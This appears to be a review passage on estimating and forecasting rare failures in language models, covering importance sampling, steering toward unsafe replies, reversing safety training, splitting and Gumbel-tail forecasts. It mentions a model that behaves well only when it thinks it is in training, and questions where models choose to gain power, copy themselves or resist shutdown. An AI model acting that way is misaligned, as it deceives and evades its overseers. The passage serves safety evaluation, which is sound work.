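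In another cluster, three models gave the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. Other models had no trouble with these questions. Both clusters would be hard to find by adjusting one blank at a time. For example, a program that checked only the numbers of students and seats might not detect that the answers were prime.

There is also some evidence that repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled replies all meant the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds.

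These errors mostly differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In the arithmetic templates, the numbers that caused trouble also differed between models. On the fruit question, Gemini had trouble with 35 × 43, while Qwen gave wrong answers to 15 × 47 in six of seven published replies. A tester would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model.

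Training models to reason before answering may make their errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, collecting eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. This is partly because the models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were also more alike. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. This chance rose in all ten comparisons. It also rose in all nine that Althoubi could repeat using only problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

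Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more scattered as reasoning gets longer. Their finding and Althoubi's could both be correct despite seeming to conflict, because the studies measure different things. Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning and looks only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter and include changes between right and wrong answers.

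Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. As the models got larger, the repeated part of the error shrank faster than the scattered part. The task is artificial, but the result suggests that the clustering seen in short arithmetic questions may not carry over to long tasks, where small random errors can build up.

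Failures can also have similar causes without occurring on similar inputs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites ErrorAtlas, a catalogue that sorts more than 10,000 failures by 83 models into 17 categories, a few of which are much more common than the rest. Knowing that a model often makes arithmetic mistakes may help a developer decide what to improve, but a tester still wouldn't know which sums to sample more often.

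Even when failures occur on only a few inputs, those inputs may be hard to recognise. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* used a program to rank safety prompts, and the program was nearly twice as good as chance at finding prompts on which Gemma later failed. But the ranking would hardly help a tester measure how many such prompts there are. More than four fifths of them fall outside the top tenth of the ranking, so even the best division of effort between the top tenth and the rest would reduce the number of prompts the tester needs to check by only about 2%.

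## Estimating probabilities too small to sample directly

Kim and colleagues had to find some failures before they could improve on direct sampling. A tester who finds none may still be able to estimate the rate from other evidence. A tester with access to the model's internal calculations can see how close it came to failing in each trial, and a developer may also have a similar model that fails far more often.

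### Four methods on very small models

Wu and Hilton posed the problem in 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the experiments described earlier, each method estimated the probability that a small model would choose a particular target token, and could run the model about 65,000 times to do so. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models had one, two or four layers, and the prompts were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as English words, hexadecimal digits or Python code.

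A model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, and at temperature zero the software picks the highest-scoring token. Two of the methods use the target token's logit to search for prompts that produce the target, then use importance sampling to correct for the search. The first calculates how much each possible token in each position would raise the target's logit on average, and favors the tokens that would raise it more when sampling prompts. It treats each position separately, so it can miss a target that becomes likely only when, say, the last two tokens match. The second takes a random walk from prompt to prompt. At each step it proposes changing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk spend more time on prompts with a high target logit.

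The other two methods don't need a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this approach *activation extrapolation*. Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading the prompt and choosing a token. The simpler method measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each random prompt, assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve, and calculates how often the gap would be zero.

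The more elaborate method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations for each prompt into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, each in a way that happens once in 10,000 prompts. Direct sampling would need about 100 million prompts to produce the target once. But 10,000 prompts should contain about one example of each unusual part, and QLD would pair them. The estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

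Wu and Hilton report the average squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which we can convert into the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search, one position at a time | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search by random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

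Searching for prompts worked better than extrapolating from activations. The random walk was the only method that improved as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even so, its estimates for the largest model were typically wrong by a factor of about five, compared with a factor of 14 for giving the same estimate for every target without using the model.

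### Estimates that don't depend on finding a failure

The search methods performed better, but Wu and Hilton were more interested in the other kind. According to ARC's post about the research, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, this is why they didn't try more advanced sampling methods, which might have performed better still.

Their main reason is that importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless the search finds a failure. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, a string of 256 binary digits that looks random. Nobody can find a prompt with a chosen hash in any practical amount of time, but it is easy to estimate that a random prompt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing that hash. The model described earlier that fails on only one 20-digit number is similar. If researchers could see from its activations that it checks 20 digits in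 turn, and that a random digit passes each check one time in ten, they could calculate a failure probability of 1 in 10²⁰ without causing the failure.

ARC also worried about a model that looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. Testers might never produce the clues that would make it misbehave. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every prompt the model could receive in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic reply over that distribution. A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate came from a search method, this would mean finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. Training to lower an estimate based on activations might reduce failures that nobody has found.

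No method can yet estimate such small probabilities for a realistic model. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its error levelled off above that of the search methods, so the two parts of the activations can't have been independent, as QLD assumes they are. Parulekar and Liu describe later work by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others, who approximate the distribution of a network's activations without sampling. Their calculation can beat sampling, even for some low-probability events, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

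The 2024 experiments were also far from ordinary use. Wu and Hilton chose each token of a prompt independently, which produced very odd prompts. They also estimated the probability of a single output token, which a developer worried about that token could block.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Ordinary measures of error don't work well for such small probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is 2 in 100,000, the squared error is 100 million times larger, even though that estimate is much more useful.

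Wu and Hilton therefore used a penalty that depends only on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

penalty = r − ln r − 1

The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and the search methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. The errors in the table above also include such an adjustment. A tester with a real model wouldn't know any true probabilities to fit the formula to.

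Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this with a penalty that stays finite at zero. If p is the true probability and e is the estimate,

penalty = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e

The small constant ε prevents the infinite penalty, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's penalty. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3 for an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion event is about 30.

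Wu and Hilton's "true" probabilities also have errors, because they are estimated from 4.3 billion reference runs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in those runs, which leaves an error of about 48%. That is still much smaller than the errors of the methods they were testing.

### Sampling from an altered model

Most of the methods published in 2026 fix one prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled reply to it fails, rather than drawing random prompts and always taking the model's top choice. This rate is the per-query failure probability, and importance sampling can estimate it if the tester has a version of the model that fails more often.

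Rico Angell and colleagues developed such a method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show why it was needed, they first sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

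Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations on safe and unsafe replies, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a *steering vector*, and adding it to the activations while the model writes makes unsafe replies more likely.
2. Keep the altered model close to the original, by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first part of the reply.
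3. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the steering, the mix and the switching point. The researchers adapted the cross-entropy method for this.
4. Sample replies from the altered model, grade them, and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 replies, and the altered model makes every failing reply 10,000 times as likely, so it fails once in ten. A thousand replies from the altered model will contain about 100 failures, each counting as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's failure rate.

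Real weights are much less even, because small differences between the models multiply over a long reply. If the altered model makes every token of one reply about 5% more likely than the original does, the reply's weight after 200 tokens is about 1/17,000. Another reply may have a weight close to 1 and dominate the estimate, which is why the second step matters.

Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked on invented facts and excessive flattery, which they measured in two of the models. It reduced the number of samples needed by more when failures were rarer.

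Some of their published estimates are far smaller. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimate a failure probability of 5 in a trillion, which rose to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model reworded the request. Direct sampling could easily check the second figure, but 10,000 replies are too few to confirm the first. When the researchers compared their estimates with direct sampling, they left out every request that had produced no failures in 10,000 replies. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

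### Biasing whole replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make rare replies common without a steering vector, using a technique that physicists use to study unlikely events in molecules. They start with a finished reply, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version by a rule biased towards replies with more of some measured property. They repeat this tens of thousands of times, then increase the bias and start again. Finally, they combine the results from all the bias levels to estimate how common each kind of reply would be without any bias.

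Researchers tried this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, looking for stories with an extreme reading age. Direct sampling of about 4 million stories found hardly any. With a similar amount of computation, the biased method estimated frequencies orders of magnitude lower. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so we should trust them only to about the nearest power of ten.

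The method also produced the rare stories, which were mostly gibberish. In one, a friend's name repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which a readability formula scores as very advanced prose. Dorman and colleagues point out that a developer could block many such stories by limiting how often a token may repeat.

Reading age suits this method because it varies gradually, so the rule can favour a story that is slightly harder to read than the last. Many failures are all or nothing, and for those, Dorman and colleagues say testers would need a substitute score that rises as a reply gets closer to failing.

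### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* uses such a score to divide one rare event into several more common ones. Suppose a model has to pass through four stages before it fails, and only 1% of the cases that reach each stage get through it. The probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million.

A tester runs 5,000 trials of the first stage, and about 50 get through. The tester copies those 50 until there are 5,000 again, continues each copy separately, and repeats the process for the remaining stages. With about 50 successes per stage, each measured probability has an error of about 14%. The four errors are as likely to cancel as to add up, so the product of the four probabilities has an error of about 28%. The method takes 20,000 trials, while direct sampling would need about 1.25 billion for the same precision.

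The calculation assumes that the copies soon diverge. If all 5,000 still resemble the 50 they came from, the true error is larger than calculated. As in an automated search, the tester also needs a score that rises gradually as a case gets closer to failure.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's small models. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the top logit when the score reaches zero. They start with a population of activations, discard those with the lowest scores, copy the rest, and move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the current threshold. They raise the threshold and repeat until the score reaches zero. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

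These methods work with activations because activations, unlike prompts, can change by tiny amounts. However, some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any possible prompt. The random steps also follow a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary prompts, and estimates for the rarest events depend on its extreme tails, where the fit is hardest to check.

With a penalty that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the penalty was greater for underestimates, because it tended to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer QLD, though it could lead a developer to spend months on a failure that hardly ever happens. On the two-layer model, QLD also beat both search methods, reversing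 Wu and Hilton's ranking. Parulekar and Liu had left out the adjustment based on true probabilities, so the search methods' estimates of zero were not corrected.

### Splitting replies as the model writes them

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole replies. The software starts, say, 10,000 replies to one prompt and gives each a weight of 1/10,000. Every few tokens, it sorts the unfinished replies into groups and makes the groups roughly equal in size by copying replies in small groups and dropping some from large ones. It adjusts the weights of the remaining replies so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the replies that failed.

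If one unusual reply has a group to itself and the software copies it 100 times, each copy has a weight of one in a million. If the software later does the same with one of those copies, each new copy has a weight of one in 100 million. The method can therefore detect failures much rarer than one in 10,000. All the text comes from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups.

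But poorly chosen groups make the estimates erratic. Early in a reply, Liu and colleagues group by the model's activations, because the first few words may not show how the text will turn out. Later they group by the grader's score for the text so far.

The paper's rarest main example is a small story-writing model that produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Each method had 14,336 samples, with which direct sampling would estimate the probability as zero about 84% of the time. The best version of the paper's method returned zero in about 3% of runs and was as precise as direct sampling with 2.16 times as many samples. With randomly formed groups, 91% of runs returned zero.

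A saving of about half is useful but modest. In a typical run, the random error was still larger than the estimate. Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average over 40 runs with the true probability, and their best versions came within about 1% to 4%. But they estimated the true probability from about 1 million samples, which implies only 13 failures and an error of about 28%, so differences of a few per cent mean very little.

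The spread between runs is more informative. The calculation that gives the 2.16-fold saving implies that Angell and colleagues' method would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling on this prompt. This suggests that savings depend heavily on the task, but it doesn't refute their 10- to 20-fold saving, which they measured on much larger models with different prompts.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. For two kinds of request, on which the model failed about 3% and 4% of the time, their estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would have. Direct sampling already works well at such rates, so their method had little room to improve on it.

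### Measuring where failures are common

Another approach is to measure failures in versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolate to the version that rarely fails. Pernice and Aranguri call this Logit Path Extrapolation in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled reply. They used Qwen 3 4B and an altered copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

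The software blends the two models' logits before choosing each token. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 (the altered copy) to 1 (the original). Starting near 1, the researchers lower α, sampling ten replies at each setting, until at least half comply with the request. They then raise α again, sampling up to 100 replies at each setting, and stop when none comply. They plot the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, fit a straight line, and extend it to α = 1.

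For example, if 10% of replies comply at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line predicts a rate of one in a million for the original model. With 100 replies at each setting, 1% is a single reply. If two replies had complied at α = 0.6, the prediction would be about 32 in a million. Measuring at more settings makes the line less sensitive to chance, but the prediction is accurate only if the logarithm of the rate keeps falling in a straight line beyond the measured range. Pernice and Aranguri found that it roughly did for their models, but warn that it may not elsewhere.

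The 30-fold saving in their title applies to sorting prompts, which is easier than measuring probabilities. They took prompts with no harmful replies in 100 attempts and divided them into those that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts and those that produced none. They then measured how reliably each method ranked the first group above the second. A method could rank them well even if all its estimates were ten times too high.

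Their method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison somewhat favored their method. They drew the importance samples from the fully altered copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep the altered model close to the original.

### Reversing a model's safety training

Developers often *fine-tune* a model, meaning that they train it further on a narrower set of examples, to make a particular failure rarer. The difference between the model before and after this training then indicates which direction makes the failure more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use it as follows. For each possible next token, they calculate

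log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 it is the model before fine-tuning. Positive values go further in the same direction, as if the developer had trained the model to fail.

The researchers next choose how strongly to amplify the failure. With too little amplification, they see hardly any failures, and with too much, almost every reply fails, so the curve levels off and its slope no longer shows how quickly failures disappear. To find a suitable setting, they generate replies at a range of settings and measure how far the token probabilities have moved. They don't grade these replies, because grading would take more resources.

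Finally, they grade 1,024 replies at the chosen setting. The share that fail gives one point on the line. The software already has the token probabilities of each failing reply, and can calculate how quickly that reply would become less likely as α falls. The average of these rates over the failing replies is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, so they don't need to grade replies at a second setting.

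In one example, the fine-tuned model should compare secret passwords in a way that leaks no timing information. At α = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 replies (about 12%) used an unsafe comparison. If the slope were 1.5, going back 5.5 units to the fine-tuned model would reduce this rate by a factor of e^(8.25), to about 1 in 32,000. A slope 10% smaller would give about 1 in 14,000.

The researchers tested the method on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to write secure code. Of the method's 41 estimates of failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. Measuring rates that low by direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of replies. In the password example, direct sampling needed about 87 times as many replies as an earlier version of the method with four graded settings.

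### How one missed route produces a confident underestimate

An altered model may fail often without failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, type A in 1 of every 100,000 replies and type B in 9 of every 100,000, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The altered model produces type A in 1 of every 10 replies, but type B in only 1 of every 100,000.

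A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model will contain about 100 type A failures, and there is a 99% chance that it contains no type B failures. In that case, the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The apparent error will be only about 10%, so the tester will see no sign that anything is missing.

The other 1% of samples contain a type B failure. That failure has a weight of 9, because the original model produces type B nine times as often as the altered one, and it alone raises the estimate to about 0.9%, or 90 times the true rate. The average estimate over all possible samples equals the true rate, which makes the method unbiased, but proof of this may not reassure someone who can run it only once.

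Reichherzer and colleagues observed both errors when they asked for whole functions instead of short expressions. They calculated a second estimate from each batch by reweighting the failures, as in importance sampling. They also measured *coverage*, the share of failures found by direct sampling whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the rate from direct sampling, so 1 is a perfect match:

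| Rate from direct sampling | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 2.9% | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the directly measured rate. The interval couldn't reflect kinds of failure that were absent from the sample. When coverage was nearly complete, reweighting was usually the more accurate method.

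Making failures more common can make this problem worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers amplified failures further than their method recommends. One estimate fell to 1/283 of the directly measured rate because the batch no longer contained a particular piece of code. With slightly weaker amplification, that piece of code had accounted for 99.1% of the estimate.

Changing the definition of a failure can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues collected samples using a strict definition of toxic text, then reused them with a looser definition that made failures about 6.6 times as common. The two methods that had targeted the strict definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder text. Liu and colleagues' own method was off by 1% to 14%, because it had also kept some ordinary replies.

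### How far researchers have checked these methods

Researchers usually check an estimate by comparing it with direct sampling, which works only for failures common enough to sample. Wu and Hilton could check probabilities as low as 1 in a billion because their models were tiny and each trial produced one token. For models with billions of parameters, the checks described here stop at around 1 in 100,000. Below that, a tester has to assume that the line stays straight or that the altered model covers every important kind of failure.

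The methods also need access to things an ordinary user may not have, such as activations, token probabilities or a second version of the model. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with public weights. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies can't use these methods as they stand.

Comparing two estimates that rest on different assumptions can provide a partial check. Reichherzer and colleagues can calculate both of their estimates from the same graded replies. In the first row of the table, the two differ by a factor of about 100, which would have given a tester with no direct count reason to doubt them. In the third row they differ only about threefold, yet both are far too low.

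## Forecasting failures beyond the size of the test

The methods above estimate how often a model fails on prompts that a tester already has or can generate. In use, the model will also receive prompts that nobody has tested, and a few may be far more dangerous than any in the test. Developers can imitate real use by running the model on prompts like the ones users send. But according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's version of this method loses resolution once failures are rare enough.

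Jones and colleagues proposed using a small test to forecast how often a model will fail on the worst prompts in a much larger unseen set. Their method uses the failure probabilities of prompts that passed the test. Suppose the model would fail on one such prompt once in a billion tries and on another once in 200. An ordinary test counts the two prompts as equally safe, though the second is far more likely to cause a failure. The probabilities of several prompts like the second may show how quickly the risk rises as the number of prompts grows.

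### The method

The tester first measures the failure probability p of every prompt in the test, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's token probabilities. The forecast then takes five steps (all logarithms are natural):

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
2. Rank the prompts by score, and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score, 2/1,000 at the second highest, and so on.
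3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts have higher scores.
4. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score we would expect among n queries. At that score S = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert Q(n) back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

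The paper's printed formula for step 4 has log n − b where it should have log n + b.

Step 1 uses a double logarithm because a rising straight line fitted directly to probabilities would eventually exceed 1. The score has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.00001 has a score of −2.44, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.60. The forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 however far the tester extends the line.

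### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a failure probability p above 0.00001 and the top 0.1% have one above 0.001. Then −log p is 11.5 at the first threshold and 6.9 at the second, so it is multiplied by 0.6 when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the forecasts are as follows.

| Queries | −log p | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
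|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.00001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

For the line, a is about −4.5 and b is about −15.6. With the misprinted formula, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.996 instead of 0.016.

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of prompts that fail more often than some threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency. Here, about one prompt in 32 million would fail more than half the time. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure. If the line described every prompt, the failure rate would be about 1 in 115,000, and 100,000 queries would have a 58% chance of at least one failure. The worst of those prompts would still fail only 8% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate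 risk could be high when no single prompt was very dangerous.

A forecast like this depends on very few measurements. If the top 0.1% of prompts had a threshold of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.083 to 0.036. With a threshold of 0.002, it would rise to 0.16. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two points helps, but another random set of test prompts would still give a different line.

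### Why the line might be straight

A theorem about maximums resembles the central limit theorem for averages. If we take large samples from almost any distribution and record the highest value in each, those values follow one of three shapes. One arises when values have a hard upper limit, and another when a single value can be far larger than all the others, as with personal wealth. The third, the Gumbel distribution, lies between these two, and Jones and colleagues named their Gumbel-tail method after it.

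In the Gumbel case, when scores are high enough, equal increases in score divide S, the share of prompts above that score, by about the same factor. In the worked example, one prompt in 1,000 scores above −1.93, one in 10,000 above −1.42 and one in 100,000 above −0.91, so each increase of 0.51 divides the share by 10. Dividing S by the same factor subtracts the same amount from log S, so a plot of log S against the score is approximately straight in this range.

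We can't tell from the theorem which of the three shapes a language model's scores will have. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution because of an analogy with training. A model's loss is an average of −log p, and its logarithm falls in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computation used in training. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst prompt might fall in the same way as n grows. This analogy is loose, and the method is better supported by the accuracy of its forecasts.

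### Forecasts of dangerous answers

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get another model to answer it. They removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, from before their training as assistants, were to give one particular sentence that answered the question. This takes a single calculation per prompt instead of thousands of sampled replies.

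The researchers split the prompts at random into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normally distributed.

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may release a model based on them.

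Jones and colleagues report errors as the average distance between the logarithms of the forecast and the true value. Converted into factors, the averages are:

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

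The first row looks bad, even though the method was usually within a factor of ten, because the other 28% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Some of the true probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, where an error of several orders of magnitude makes no practical difference. But a developer would still want to know in advance which forecasts will be far off, and the method gives no margin of error.

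Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error for the worst prompt from about 105-fold to about 22-fold. The log-normal forecast hardly improved, however, because most of the extra prompts were ordinary and provided little information about the extremes. Its estimates of the share of prompts above a threshold got worse with more data.

In an article on Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but this figure covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The 72% figure is the fairer summary because it covers all the test sizes.

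### Measuring whole replies

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can word the same information in many ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* therefore includes a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies that contained the key word. They left out a question if the model failed more than half the time on any prompt in a preliminary sample of 100.

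The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This is much better than 47, but the task was also easier. The probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred replies, and the largest forecast was for 10,000 prompts. Simply assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of about a factor of three. (The paper gives the average absolute error of the forecasts as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in an appendix.)

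The most useful result is that the forecast gave advance warning in 75% of cases where no prompt failed more than half the time in testing but one did in deployment. That figure doesn't account for false alarms.

The method needs ten prompts with measurable failure probabilities, so a tester who relies on sampling must see some failures before making a forecast. In this experiment, when fewer than ten prompts had produced a bad reply after 100 attempts each, the researchers raised the number of attempts to 500. A tester can forecast from a test with no failures only if they can read token probabilities and name in advance the words that would count as a failure.

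Estimating one prompt's failure probability with less computation would ease this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using estimates from its splitting method in the forecast. Angell and colleagues report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that their estimates for one set of queries, combined with extreme value theory, accurately predicted both the average and the worst-case risk on held-out queries. A tester can also save effort by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the ten worst.

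### Forecasts of misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also studied a case in which, unlike in those experiments, nobody was trying to make the model fail. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions such as "You are an assistant for a law firm". Some of these instructions may unintentionally make the model behave worse.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. They combined these with 107 two-option questions. In each question, the bad option would give the model more power, keep it running, or let it copy itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown for an update. The failure probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the bad option.

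For single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Many of these forecasts were easy because at least one system prompt in the test had already made the bad option more likely than the alternative. When no prompt in the test had done so, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined the probabilities over ten questions, the log-normal method did slightly better, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.07.

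The Gumbel-tail method had a much clearer advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would make the model choose the bad option. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method.

This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments on dangerous answers. It comes from one model and a small set of artificial questions, and a model that picks the bad option on a questionnaire may not do the same thing during a real task.

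### How far the line can go

None of these experiments used a real deployment. The largest simulated one had 500,000 queries, which the researchers produced by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000 prompts, and most had under 100,000. They kept the sizes small so that they could check the answers. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six factors of ten, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. Encouragingly, with 1,000 test prompts, the average error for the worst prompt stayed between 16-fold and 29-fold across all the deployment sizes tested, but we don't know whether it would stay in that range for another four factors of ten.

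The straight line also rises without limit, so a developer who extends it far enough will always forecast a prompt that fails almost every time. No such prompt exists for the scattered model described at the start, which fails once in 10,000 replies on every prompt. Real models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a test of 1,000 prompts would not reveal a limit on the failure rate that only takes effect at one prompt in a million.

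The researchers also assumed that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest building tests from past queries or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment. Neither step would fully protect against people who change their prompts based on what works.

### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

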